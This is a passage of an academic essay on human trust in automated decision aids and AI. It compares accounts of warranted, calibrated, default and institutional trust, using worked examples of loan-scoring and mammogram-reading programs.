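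Having both halves also protects the definition from a problem that later led Tallant to give up the commitment account, including his own repair. In an example from Tallant (2022), in *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, Elizabeth has ordered food for an important work dinner when a friend texts her about the caterer's dire record. It is too late to arrange anything else, so she goes on relying on the firm. She doesn't doubt that it is committed to delivering on time, only that it can. The commitment accounts imply that she still trusts it. By the definition of Jacovi and colleagues she does not, because she no longer thinks the firm capable. (Tallant now holds that we trust someone to do something if we believe that they ought to do it and that they would if called upon.)

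Hilary's case is harder for them because she buys elsewhere, so it is unclear whether she "accepts vulnerability" to the online shop. If acceptance requires actual exposure, a radiologist stops trusting her program on the day the hospital's licence for it runs out, which seems wrong. Acceptance is better read as a willingness, as Mayer and colleagues did. The definition of distrust does not need this adjustment. Its "therefore" has the same effect as Tallant's repair, so a radiologist who ignores the program only because she is in a hurry does not distrust it.

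### Why there must be a risk

Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires perceived risk. They start from the view that trust exists to make other people's behaviour predictable enough to work with. If nothing can go wrong, the user does not need to anticipate what the model will do. They define risk as an undesirable event that is possible but not certain, and the user must see the event as both undesirable and uncertain.

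Their example is a model that scores applicants for credit. A loan officer who uses it risks lending to someone who later defaults. She can trust the model only if she minds that outcome and understands that the score might be wrong. An applicant risks an undeserved refusal or too high an interest rate, so his trust in the model concerns a different contract from hers.

This condition rules out many experiments. Jacovi and colleagues examined ERASER, a collection of seven datasets used to test explanations of language models. They asked whether each task takes a person some effort, using text length as a rough measure, and whether a mistake would matter. Only two or three tasks qualified. One was to work out from a scientific article whether a treatment had raised or lowered some outcome in a clinical trial. If a task is trivial, a participant can see the answer for herself and doesn't depend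 on the model, so asking whether she trusts it measures "neither trust nor trustworthiness".

### A model that is right half the time

People in explainable AI often say that users should trust a model to be correct. To show what this could mean, Jacovi and colleagues imagine two models that each answer a yes-or-no question with 50 percent accuracy. One guesses at random, while the other is right more often on some kinds of case than on others, and an explanation shows the user this pattern.

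To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the second model assesses 1,000 loan applications, half from salaried applicants and half from self-employed ones. It is right on 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, or 500 in all (450 plus 50). A loan officer working alone is right on 70 percent of each group, or 700 in all. If she knows only the model's overall accuracy, she should ignore it. Once she can see the pattern in its errors, she can follow it on salaried applicants and decide the others herself, which gets 800 right (450 plus 350). She could even reverse its answers for the self-employed and get 900 right. No explanation could help her use the random model, because its errors have no such pattern.

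Jacovi and colleagues conclude that a user who trusts a model's correctness is trusting her own ability to tell when the model is right and when it is wrong, rather than the model's general performance. This ability is a form of resolution in Murphy's sense.

In this example, the explanation didn't change the model's answers, so if it made the model more trustworthy, trustworthiness depends partly on what the user can see. Jacovi and colleagues accept this awkward consequence, and say that a model that hides such signals is less trustworthy because it fails to uphold some contracts. The model in this example also breaks a contract that the loan officer may not care about. It gives self-employed applicants no reason to trust it to treat them fairly.

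### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it comes from the model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model actually reaches its decisions, and that reasoning must match what she expects of good reasoning. They compare this to trusting a doctor who cites studies. The patient need not understand the studies, as long as they are respectable and support the doctor's claims. The user's expectation can be modest, for instance that a text classifier should not base its decision on the number of commas.

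Simplicity alone doesn't give a user intrinsic trust in a model. A layperson can easily follow a small decision tree (a flow chart of simple tests) through a difficult diagnosis, but she gains no intrinsic trust because she doesn't know what good reasoning about the diagnosis would look like.

An expert's expectations can also be wrong. A radiologist with a mistaken theory about a type of shadow might trust a program because it appears to apply the same theory. Jacovi and colleagues would say that her trust is unwarranted, because an expectation is relevant only if it helps to uphold the contract. That seems right, but she can't tell from the explanation that her trust is unwarranted.

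Trust is extrinsic when it comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Since people learn about behaviour by testing it, Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". The evidence may be the model's results in actual use or on a test set, which is a collection of cases with known answers. Test sets can be designed to check particular contracts, for example by comparing accuracy across large groups of people of different races. But the known answers must be correct, the cases must resemble those the user will meet later, and the score must measure what the contract requires.

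When the evaluation doesn't match the contract, a system can judge users' trust against the wrong standard, as a recent experiment shows. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot system that continually estimates both the user's trust and the model's trustworthiness, and intervenes when the two differ too much. Participants worked on tasks in hiring, finance and law. The system took its first estimate of the model's trustworthiness, 0.925, from the model's score on a general benchmark. Participants' initial trust averaged 0.658, so the system classed all 15 sessions as undertrust before the conversations began. Ding and colleagues list this as a defect of their design, because the benchmark score was a poor indicator of how well the model would do these tasks.

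Extrinsic trust can also come through experts. A radiologist may trust a program because a specialist she respects has examined it. The specialist need not trust the program herself, since she does not depend on its results. Jacovi and colleagues leave the question of what makes the specialist trustworthy to theories of trust between people. Most operators can neither inspect a model nor test it, so a large part of deciding whether to trust it is deciding whether to trust the experts who have examined it.

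### Changing the model and measuring again

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate warranted and unwarranted trust with a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better interfaces, so a good interface may well accompany a good model, but it doesn't improve the predictions. If a user trusts the predictions because of the interface, making them worse will not affect her trust, so her trust is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

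This suggests a test with three steps:

1. Measure the user's trust in the model.
2. Change the model's real trustworthiness, for instance by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure the trust again.

The size of the change indicates how much of the trust is warranted. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) makes the second step a requirement for studies of explanations. Miller, who co-wrote the 2021 definitions, argues that a finding that an explanation raises trust is meaningless unless the researcher knows how trustworthy the model is.

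Ding and colleagues came close to running the test. An observer introduced flaws into the chatbot's work on 25 occasions, and on 16 of them the estimate of the participant's trust did not change. This is weak evidence that the trust was unwarranted. The estimate depended mainly on whether participants adopted the chatbot's output, and their own ratings counted for only about 15 percent. The observer also judged how serious each flaw was without measuring it, and some participants may not have noticed the flaws.

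The Royal Majesty's officers went through an accidental version of the same test. When the antenna cable came loose, their GPS receiver became much less trustworthy, and they trusted it as much as before. By the three-step test, none of their trust was warranted. But it rested at least partly on three and a half years of good service, and they would never have trusted a receiver that failed every month as much. Their trust was therefore warranted by the definition, which requires only that *some* change in capability would have changed it. The test detects only responses to the change the experimenter makes, in the time she allows. If trust doesn't change, it may rest on something irrelevant like the interface, or the user may not yet have seen any sign of the change in capability.

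The definition is too easy to satisfy, because even a user who trusts a program for its appealing interface would presumably stop trusting it if it got every case obviously wrong. It makes more sense to treat warrant as a matter of degree, as the test does, and to specify which changes in the model the user should be able to detect.

### Warranted trust is not the same as calibrated trust

Jacovi and colleagues treat "warranted" as equivalent to "calibrated" in Lee and See's sense, and others have followed them. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, use the phrase "calibrated, or warranted trust". *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), which validates questionnaires about trust in AI, likewise treats unwarranted trust as trust that isn't calibrated with trustworthiness.

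Two simple cases show that they differ. Suppose, as before, that an operator's trust is the percentage of an aid's recommendations she expects to be correct, and that it is always 20 points too high. When the aid is right 70 percent of the time, her trust is 90 percent. A researcher then degrades the aid to 50 percent, and her trust falls to 70. Her trust has fallen by exactly as much as the aid's accuracy, so she passes the test perfectly, but she overtrusts the aid both before and after. If she is right 65 percent of the time on her own, she will keep following the degraded aid even though she is more accurate than it is.

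An operator might trust a program to be right 80 percent of the time because it has a polished interface, and the program might happen to be right that often. Her trust is then perfectly calibrated but unwarranted, and it becomes harmful if an update makes the program less accurate without changing the interface.

Jacovi and colleagues note that a trustworthy model can attract unwarranted trust, and that this trust will not be betrayed. This is hard to reconcile with their view that warranted and calibrated trust are equivalent. Miller's follow-up contains the same confusion. In a table, Miller classes all trust in a trustworthy machine as warranted, but in the surrounding text he says that the trust must not be coincidental.

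The test measures how much trust changes when the aid's capability changes, so it is closer to a test of resolution than of calibration. It could cover both if researchers also compared the level of trust with the aid's capability before and after the change. They should also check the direction in which trust moves, because the definition as written requires only that it change. An operator whose trust fell whenever the aid improved, perhaps because a better aid disagreed with her more often, would satisfy it. Among the non-experts in Ding and colleagues' finance sessions, estimated trust rose slightly on average after the observer introduced a flaw.

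Experiments have found people behaving somewhat like the first operator. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people learned the right answers afterwards, they adjusted their reliance on a language model to how reliable it was. But when they were unsure of their own answer, even an unhelpful model persuaded them 61 percent of the time. These results are about reliance, which is not quite what the definition covers, but they show people responding to an adviser's quality while still relying on it far too much.

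Organisational researchers tend to define trust more broadly. Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley's 2020 review of research on human trust in AI covers both cognitive and emotional trust, and links emotional trust especially to systems that seem human. Jacovi and colleagues define trust through a belief about capability, not feelings, so under their definition liking a program for its friendly voice would be either unwarranted trust or not trust at all. A manager who wants to know why staff accept a system needs the broader definition, but judging whether they *should* accept it requires the causal test.

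Human-likeness has one role in the narrower account. Jacovi and colleagues reserve "trust" for automation to which the user attributes intent, and call the rest reliance. Their reason is that people do attribute intent to AI systems. Under this definition, two radiologists could hold the same belief about the same program and take the same risk, but only the one who thinks of it as a sort of colleague would trust it. The test for warrant would work equally well for both, so it is unclear what this restriction achieves.

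### Who is bound by the contract

One objection to this approach is that users rarely know what the contract is. Few radiologists could list everything they expect of a mammogram program, and two in the same department might give different lists. Duenser and Douglas similarly say that whether principles such as fairness and privacy are part of a person's "trust-contract" depends on her beliefs and priorities.

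Jacovi and colleagues can reply that contracts may be implicit. People often notice an expectation only when it isn't met. One of Ding and colleagues' participants said that misused legal terms destroy trust in professional work, even when the translation may be to blame. This reply is fair for users, but a researcher running the three-step test must know the contract beforehand to choose which ability to damage. Jacovi and colleagues therefore ask developers to state which contracts their models maintain, so that users don't assume others.

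A more serious objection is that a contract with a model binds nobody. A program has no commitment to find tumours, just as Hawley's shelf has no commitment to hold up a vase. Any obligation belongs to the people who built or sold the program. Jacovi and colleagues partly agree, since one of their reasons for choosing the word "contract" is that it implies an obligation on the developer. But they also classify trust in the developer as trust between people, which falls outside their definition, and say that the question of whether such trust is warranted is ill-defined. Their account therefore leaves out the only party that can have an obligation. Duenser and Douglas warn that treating an AI system as though it had intentions can obscure its developers' responsibility and help them avoid being held to account.

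The definitions still hold despite this objection if "contract" just means a specification of what the aid is supposed to do. A researcher can test whether a program meets a specification, and whether an operator's trust depends on its doing so, even if no one has promised anything. But this reading omits what separated trust from reliance in Hawley's account, which is that the other party has made a commitment and can betray us.

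Another problem with requiring perceived risk is that it excludes some of the operators who most need attention. Suppose the second officer of the Royal Majesty had believed the GPS could not fail. He would have perceived no risk, and so by definition would not have trusted the receiver. Lee and See's definition covers him, since it requires only that the situation be uncertain, whether or not he notices. Jacovi and colleagues might answer that he knew receivers can lose their signal, and would have said so if asked. But he doesn't seem to have had this in mind during his watch.

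## Default trust, given without deliberation

Some philosophers would call the second officer's unthinking reliance on the Royal Majesty's GPS an ordinary case of trust. In their view, people often trust without judging anyone's reliability, and notice their trust mainly when it fails. The moral philosopher Margaret Urban Walker called this "default trust" in *Moral Repair* (2006), a book about how people recover from wrongdoing.

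### Zones of default trust

Wilburn (2007), in a review of Walker's *Moral Repair*, explains default trust as a background sense of security that comes from a community's institutions and standard practices. Walker describes "zones of default trust" in which people feel relatively safe. *Trust in Future IT Environments* quotes a passage in which she says that people in such a zone think they know what is normal, what is out of place, and "what to expect and whom to trust", though they do not think they are utterly protected.

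A subway is one zone of default trust. Buechner (2020), in *A Revision of the Buechner–Tavani Model of Digital Trust*, describes passengers on a platform who have never met but trust each other to leave enough room that nobody is in danger. Default trust can also be diffuse, attaching to an organisation rather than to anyone in it. For example, a traveller may resent an airline for dismal service without resenting any of its employees.

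For Walker these expectations are normative. The passenger thinks strangers ought to keep their distance, as well as predicting that they will, and would resent a shove even on a line where shoving was common. This makes the idea awkward to apply to machines. Walker accepts that we talk of trusting a bridge, but according to Wilburn she thinks trusting people also involves attributing certain motives to them.

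### Buechner and Tavani's model

The philosophers Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani extended default trust to software in 2011. Their model has five conditions for A to trust B, where either may be a person or an artificial agent:

1. A has a normative expectation that B will do a certain thing.
2. B is responsible for doing it.
3. A is disposed to expect that B will do it responsibly.
4. A's expectation can be mistaken.
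5. Once the first four conditions hold, A develops a disposition to trust B.

The fifth condition uses the word the list is supposed to explain, so the model is a weak definition. But it does show what makes the trust a default. Without the disposition, Buechner says, A would have to keep checking that the other conditions held.

The model differs from calibration in that a good record is not enough to justify trust. Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational … Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, imagines that Jack has done a task every time Jill asked. If that is all she knows, she should not trust him to do it again, because he may have done it only when he felt like it. Buechner thinks the same worry arises with digital agents. It seems weaker there, because a mammogram program has no inclinations that could change. But a radiologist who relied on its record could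 still go wrong if the software or the patient population changed. Knowing who was responsible for monitoring such changes would give her a further reason to trust it.

Buechner's 2020 revision added self-trust, by requiring that A meet the same five conditions toward herself. One argument for this is that A must decide whether B deserves her trust, and has no reason to accept her own conclusion if she doesn't trust her own reasoning. A possible objection is that a person too tired to drive may distrust herself and trust a friend to drive instead. Buechner replies that the tired person still trusts herself to recognise that she is unfit to drive. Similarly, an operator with little confidence in her own diagnoses may sensibly rely on a program, but she still needs some confidence in her ability to tell when to rely on it.

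The 2025 paper then argues that artificial agents can't meet these conditions by themselves. Buechner claims that they have no self and so cannot understand what it is for *them* to be responsible for something. This claim is contested, and Buechner leaves much of the argument for it to a separate book. People can still trust such an agent as a surrogate for the people who run an institution, as they trust an airline's ticket machine in place of its staff. The trust holds unless there is good reason against it, just as we assume that a bird can fly until we learn that it is a penguin. A machine that isn't working properly stops being a surrogate, and trusting it is then irrational.

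When a ticket machine breaks, the user usually notices because no ticket comes out. A decision aid that has stopped working properly may go on producing advice that looks the same as before. Under Buechner's rule, the operator should withdraw her trust when the aid malfunctions, but default trust gives her no reason to look for the malfunction.

### Hoffman's modes of trust

Robert Hoffman and colleagues (2013) treated default trust as one of several ways people trust automation. Others include swift, negative, contingent and absolute trust. "Swift trust" comes from research on temporary teams, whose members have to work together before they know each other. Hoffman was sure that his word processor would crash on long documents, which looks like negative trust. Contingent trust, unlike absolute trust, depends on the circumstances.

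One of their examples is a backup drive, which is easy to trust by default because its owner can copy files to it for years without needing any of them back. If she never tries to restore a file, she may not learn that the drive has failed until her computer fails too.

Hoffman and colleagues contrast this with weather forecasters, who say they never trust their tools and always look for disconfirming evidence. Yet forecasters use computer models every day and may think highly of them. In Lee and See's terms, a forecaster who expects a model to help her has some trust in it, even if she says she doesn't. She refuses to treat the model's output as settled, which suggests that she uses "trust" to mean something other than a favourable attitude.

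### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes the kind of trust that the forecasters refuse to give. To trust something to do a job, in this sense, is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do its job, and to deflect questions about whether to keep accepting it.

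Nguyen's main example is a climbing rope. A beginner halfway up a wall may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use, and she is already relying on one to save her life, but she can't stop worrying about it. One training method has climbers jump off just above their last anchor point repeatedly until they are bored. Eventually they stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb, which is when, on Nguyen's account, they have come to trust it. The jumps provide some evidence about the rope, but the beginner already had plenty of evidence and lacked the attitude of trust.

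Nguyen's definition of trust doesn't require the trusted thing to have motives, so people can trust a rope, the ground, or a phone's calendar. Someone who trusts his calendar goes to the appointments it lists and assumes he is free when it lists none. Nguyen presents this as a second kind of trust that often accompanies trust between people, not as a replacement for accounts of interpersonal trust.

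Part of the evidence comes from Nguyen's own experience. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit his car head-on, he no longer trusted other drivers. He relied on them as much as before and would have given the same estimate of their goodwill, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. The case shows that trust can change while beliefs and reliance do not. It doesn't quite show that there is a separate kind of trust, because Lee and See also allow feelings to lower trust when beliefs stay the same.

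Nguyen's more distinctive claim is that this attitude lets people settle some questions and spend their attention elsewhere, since they can't check everything. He compares it to a resolution, which works only if a person doesn't reconsider it at every temptation. Trust in a tool lets its output feed directly into a person's thinking, much as her memory does. He uses this to explain why people feel betrayed by some objects and not others. A collapsed bookshelf is only annoying, but a driver feels betrayed when her steering fails because the car was working almost as part of her.

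Coliva (2025) goes further in *Hinge trust*. Drawing on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, she describes a basic trust in people, objects and our own senses that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. That may well be true of trust in our eyesight, but it is less plausible for trust in a program that a hospital recently bought, since a radiologist can doubt the program and still have every other means of learning about the patient.

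### First trust in a new aid

Operators have no experience with a new decision aid, so experiments are needed to find out whether they trust it from the start. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports the classic work, a set of three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer.

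Students in one study considered a decision aid trustworthy and reliable before they had seen how it performed. After seeing an aid make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters explained why the aid might err. The explanation raised their trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them.

These results only partly support default trust. They show that people can start with a good opinion of an aid they know little about. But a student who rates an aid has at least considered the question, so her rating can't show that she would have trusted it without thinking. The students' trust also wasn't very resistant to counter-evidence. Nguyen's climber would not give up on ropes after finding a bad one, whereas the students seem to have expected so much of the aid that ordinary errors counted heavily against it.

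People's initial trust in AI assistants may be more guarded. Participants in Ding and colleagues' 2026 chatbot experiment began with only moderate trust. The experiment was too small, and its benchmark too unsuitable, to show whether they trusted the chatbot too little, but they don't seem to have taken its competence for granted. They might have begun to after a month of good answers.

### The conflict with calibration

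An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches what the aid can do, and keeping it calibrated seems to require her to keep judging the aid. Default trust means she doesn't have to. Questioning every recommendation would take as much effort as working without the aid, but she can't catch its errors if she never questions it. Lee and See accept both points, holding that trust guides people through complexity they can't fully analyse and that it should be appropriate.

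Nguyen warns of a new form of gullibility, in which people are too quick to build any new technology into their thinking. The risk is greater with software than with rope, because a company can change how a search engine works without its users knowing. They then go on trusting it even though it no longer works as it did when they decided to trust it.

The best defence of default trust is that it can be sound without examination, provided the operator would withdraw it if the aid became less reliable. This is close to Jacovi and colleagues' idea of warranted trust, which doesn't require constant deliberation. Nguyen's account is compatible with this defence, because people drop the unquestioning attitude when they have strong enough reasons. But the attitude saves effort only if they keep it despite weaker reasons, and a gradual decline in an aid's reliability may produce only weak reasons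 for a long time.

An operator could accept an aid's advice in each case without questioning it while she, or somebody else, checks the aid's overall performance. Nguyen imagines a researcher named Esi who treats her memory in a similar way. Esi studies how unreliable memory is and accepts that this applies to her own, but she still trusts it as long as she doesn't question what she remembers about breakfast or her next appointment.

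Suppose a clinic handles 100 cases a day with an aid that is right 95 percent of the time. The operator accepts its advice without question, but a colleague independently checks five random cases each day, and the clinic starts questioning the aid if two or more are wrong. If errors occur independently, this check raises a false alarm on about 2 percent of days. If the aid's accuracy falls to 45 percent, the check has an 87 percent chance of detecting the drop on the first day. The clinic can therefore withdraw trust quickly even when the operator gives it without deliberation.

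A smaller decline is harder to catch. If accuracy falls to 85 percent, the chance of detection is about 16 percent a day, so detection takes six days on average. In that time the aid makes about 60 more errors than it would have made before the decline. The colleague also needs to know the right answers, which may take months or years to arrive for a mammogram. The check must also be independent, unlike the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty.

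The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' study withdrew their trust after errors, including from reliable aids. A defence of default trust therefore also requires operators to respond to a fall in reliability and not simply to mistakes, which even a good aid will make.

Default trust doesn't have to cover everything an aid does. Nguyen trusts pavements, distrusts icy ground, and has no settled attitude to the average hiking path, where he reacts to bumps as they come. In the earlier example of a thousand cases, the most successful operator followed the aid on the 700 routine cases and decided the 300 unusual ones herself. She could trust the aid without question on the routine cases and save her attention for the rest, but she couldn't rely on habit to notice which cases were unusual.

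## Impersonal trust in the institutions behind a system

In the clinic with the daily checks, the operator could accept the aid's advice without question because a colleague was watching its error rate. Her trust in the program was partly trust in the colleague. Most operators depend in the same way on people they will probably never meet, who built the aid, tested it and approved it for sale. Work in sociology and philosophy suggests that apparent trust in a machine is largely trust in the people, rules and institutions behind it.

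### Who guards the guardians?

People can't test a drug before they swallow it or a skyscraper before they walk in, so they depend on someone else's assessment. The sociologist Susan Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, calls the person who depends on others the principal and the one who acts for her the agent. Shapiro defines trust as a relationship in which the principal hands over resources, authority or responsibility in the hope of some future return. Unlike Lee and See's rival definition, this one doesn't depend on the principal's state of mind. By Shapiro's definition, a radiologist who uses a program she doubts still has a trust relationship with the company that made it.

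Trust is impersonal when the principal has no personal ties to the agent and can't specify, observe or judge the agent's work. Shapiro treats impersonality as a matter of degree. A radiologist can ask a colleague down the corridor how he tested a program he wrote, but if the program came from a large company abroad, she has to accept what the company publishes.

Contracts are a limited remedy, because the principal needs to know what to ask for and how to tell whether she got it. Many people hire a mechanic because they can't tell whether the parts of their car work. Societies therefore create what Shapiro calls guardians of trust, such as licensing bodies, inspectors, auditors and insurers. But the guardians are agents too, and when Shapiro asks who guards them, the answer is "Trust does." Most principals are no better at judging an auditor than at judging the company he audits.

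Her examples come mostly from finance. An accounting firm might get half its revenue from one client, so an honest but unfavorable report on that client could ruin the firm. Some swindlers sought out inspections, hoping for a careless or corrupt inspector, because passing attracts customers. Others told investors that an insurance company protected their money, when the insurer had no assets and the swindlers often ran it themselves. Failures like these lead to more guardians, whom people must also trust.

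Guardians also tend to enforce procedures, because outsiders can seldom specify the right result. A surgeon or an auditor can follow every basic procedure and still make a bad decision. Similarly, a regulator can confirm that the maker of a decision aid ran the required tests, but the aid may still do badly in a particular hospital.

Shapiro admits to generalizing broadly, and the article has no figures on how often guardians fail. Shapiro ends by asking why agents so rarely cheat when they have so many opportunities.

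### Trust in systems

Shapiro quotes the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to explain why guardians exist. Luhmann argued that controlling trust is a full-time job, so anyone who doesn't do it for a living has to rely on a specialist.

Luhmann, in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000, first published in 1988), distinguishes trust from confidence. A person has confidence when she doesn't consider any alternative, as when she leaves the house each morning without a weapon. She trusts when she knows she might be disappointed and chooses to go ahead anyway, as when she hires a babysitter. If confidence fails she blames others, and if trust fails she regrets her own choice. Luhmann says a visit to the doctor can be seen as either unavoidable confidence in the medical system or a risky decision.

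A radiologist's use of a program is similarly ambiguous. If her hospital installed it years ago and everybody uses it, she may simply have confidence in how the hospital does things. If she recommended buying it, she trusts it. (Luhmann's vocabulary is awkward here, since his "confidence" is close to what Walker called default trust.)

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, the British sociologist Anthony Giddens (1990) treats trust as a kind of confidence. He thinks it is usually a continuous state, and he rejects the requirement that people consciously weigh alternatives. People place much of this trust in what he calls expert systems, meaning bodies of technical and professional knowledge, not software. For example, Giddens goes upstairs in his house without fear, although he knows little about how architects and builders work. He has to trust their competence, but his faith is mainly in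 the knowledge they applied. That faith rests partly on experience that such systems generally work. Regulators that license machines or oversee aircraft makers add some protection.

This faith seems better placed in a staircase than in most AI programs. Builders can calculate the load a stair will bear from long-established engineering principles. A program that learned to read mammograms from examples has no comparable theory behind it, so faith in it is mostly faith in whoever designed and ran the tests.

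Giddens also describes "access points", where lay people meet someone who represents the system. For a patient, the radiologist is an access point to medicine. The radiologist's access point to the program may be a sales representative. The representative's manner is poor evidence of how well the program finds tumours.

### Engineers who stand behind their work

Lee and See mention impersonal trust only once. Citing the organisational researcher Roderick Kramer, they say that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation that govern the role, not because of any particular engineer's ability.

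The philosopher Philip Nickel writes in *Trust in engineering* that users rely directly on a bridge or a heart monitor, and presume that the engineers who "stand behind" it designed it with care, even though they can't name those engineers. He calls this trust linear but indirect, because it passes from the user through the technology to the engineer.

People's reactions to failures show whom they had been trusting. When the first Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, killing dozens of workers, much of the blame fell on the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, who had extended a type of design beyond its earlier range without enough testing. The collapse damaged confidence in the whole engineering profession, and many new Canadian engineers still receive a ring at a ceremony to remind them of their responsibility. After more recent failures, such as the Volkswagen emissions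 scandal and the bridge collapse in Genoa, the public also lost trust in the companies and the government bodies that oversaw them. Nickel attributes this wider distrust to the larger part that states, companies and auditors now play in managing technological risk.

Nickel doesn't think this fully explains trust in automation. Nobody relies on an engineer for a particular result, such as the mark on this morning's mammogram. The account also applies equally well to bannisters and buses, so it doesn't explain what is special about trusting automated systems. Both points are fair, but the second barely weakens the claim about institutions, because an operator's trust in a decision aid might really be much like her trust in a bus.

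### The sanction of authority

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, apply Giddens's ideas to AI. They write about the general public, whom they describe as subject to AI rather than users of it. Mayer and colleagues' model of trust fits the public badly because people often don't know when they are dealing with AI, lack the expertise to assess it, and can seldom refuse it.

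Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can only trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the wider arrangement of rules that companies must follow and resources for enforcing them, not the companies themselves. Using categories from Giddens, they say this institution needs three things: signs that people can interpret, as they interpret a doctor's white coat; norms, with visible penalties for breaking them; and somebody with the power to impose those penalties. In 2021 they found plenty of ethical principles for AI, little guidance on how to carry them out, and no adequate system of outside auditing.

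Their remedy centres on having developers document how they trained and tested a system and what they meant it for, in a form that independent auditors could check. Decisions about particular systems would build up into something like case law. The public would need "the sanction of authority provided by suitably expert auditors", but would not need to read any of this material or trust individual AI systems.

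Knowles and Richards therefore think that explaining to the public how an AI system works could reduce trust, because it implies that ordinary people have to understand the system to be safe. Auditors still need explanations. Knowles and Richards offer no experiment or survey to support their claim about public explanations or their broader thesis that the public distrusts AI because regulation is weak, though both are plausible.

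They also argue that trying to earn the public's trust forces developers to become more trustworthy. But Shapiro's swindlers earned trust by imitating the signs of oversight, so the argument holds only if the auditors can tell a sound system from one that is merely presented well.

Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, starting from the European Union's AI Act, which aims to promote "trustworthy AI". They argue that trust belongs to a network of people and institutions, not just to the program, so regulation should cover everyone who helps make the system or supplies the information it uses.

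Like the public, operators rely on others' assurance that a system is fit to use, but they know when they are using it and can overrule it. An auditor's approval of a program can't settle whether a radiologist should accept the mark it makes on a particular image.

The radiologist who uses a program is also part of what the public trusts. Knowles and Richards point out that a biased AI component may do no harm if a person in the system compensates for it. Suppose a regulator approves a program on the understanding that a radiologist will check its results, and she stops checking because the regulator approved it. Neither is then catching the program's mistakes, and the patient, who trusts them both, has no way to find out. Klincewicz argues in *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that a patient's warranted trust in medical advice depends on whether the doctor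 is in a position to trust the research or practice it comes from. Doctors didn't design these programs, and Klincewicz expects that patients who come to harm may feel betrayed by doctors who adopted the programs too easily.

### A cleared mammogram program

In the United States, a company generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a program for reading mammograms. For most such programs, the company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A radiologist who knows that a program has clearance can infer that someone outside the company has examined evidence about it for a stated use. This helps her a good deal, since she could hardly have gathered the evidence herself.

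An invented example shows what she still doesn't know. Suppose the company tested the program on mammograms from 500 women with cancer, and it found 450 of the cancers, or 90 percent. It found 380 of the 400 cancers in women with mostly fatty breast tissue (95 percent) and 70 of the 100 in women with dense tissue (70 percent), in which tumours are harder to see.

At the radiologist's clinic, half the women with cancer have dense tissue. The program will find about 82.5 percent of cancers there, compared with 90 percent in the test, although nobody has made a mistake and the program works exactly as it did in the test. For a patient with dense tissue, the figure is 70 percent, so a radiologist who knows only the overall test result overtrusts the program by 20 points. Even if she knows the 70 percent figure, she can't tell from it whether the program has missed a tumour in this patient.

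Then the company updates the program. On the same test images, the new version finds 395 of the 400 cancers in fatty tissue but only 60 of the 100 in dense tissue.

| Version | Fatty tissue | Dense tissue | Company's test | Radiologist's clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 70% | 90% | 82.5% |
| Updated | 98.75% | 60% | 91% | 79.4% |

The company can truthfully report an improvement, while the clinic misses about six more cancers in every 200. The update may not need a new clearance either, because a 2022 law exempts changes that follow a company plan the FDA has authorised in advance. Even if the software stays the same, a new scanner at the clinic could make the program less accurate if the company had tested the program on images from other machines. In each case the clinic would be doing something like what Cooper did with his bridge, using a design outside the conditions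 in which it had been shown to work.

### Low specificity, and what one operator can test

Trust based only on clearance therefore has little functional specificity, because it applies to the whole program, and little temporal specificity, because it changes only when the regulator acts. In the earlier example of a thousand cases, the operator who expected 80 percent accuracy on every case had the kind of trust that an official average produces.

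Institutional trust can also be misplaced from the start. The guardian may be corrupt or incompetent, as Shapiro feared, or it may be honest but apply a standard that the operator doesn't share. Nickel imagines a recruiter using a program designed to be fair by ignoring applicants' sex, age and name. If she thinks fairness requires affirmative action, the program will work against her values even if it works as its designers intended.

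The usual defence is that no operator can test every aid personally. For example, if 5 women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, a radiologist would have to read about 20,000 mammograms to see 100 cancers. At 50 a day, it would take 400 working days to get a rough estimate of one program's accuracy, and the company might well have updated the program by then. Scientists are in the same position. Klincewicz quotes the philosopher John Hardwig's observation that researchers rely on other people's work, which they lack the time and expertise to verify.

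This shows that the operator needs somebody else to do the testing, but not that one national approval is enough. A hospital group with 20 radiologists reads those 20,000 mammograms in 20 working days, although it has to wait longer to learn which cancers the program missed. It can calculate separate results for dense tissue and repeat the test after each update. Under Nickel's conditions for warranted trust, an operator can rely on her peers' judgement as well as her own experience, so this kind of evidence counts. She would still have to trust the hospital's figures, so Shapiro's regress doesn't stop. But the figures would come from patients like hers, and she could ask the people who compiled them.

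## The view that AI can be relied on but not trusted

Several philosophers think that people can rely on an AI program but cannot trust it. In their view, a radiologist can rely on a mammogram program as she relies on a lamp to come on, but she can trust only people, such as the program's makers, its regulators and the colleagues who compiled her hospital's figures on it. When she accepts those figures, she is trusting those colleagues.

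### Betrayal and disappointment

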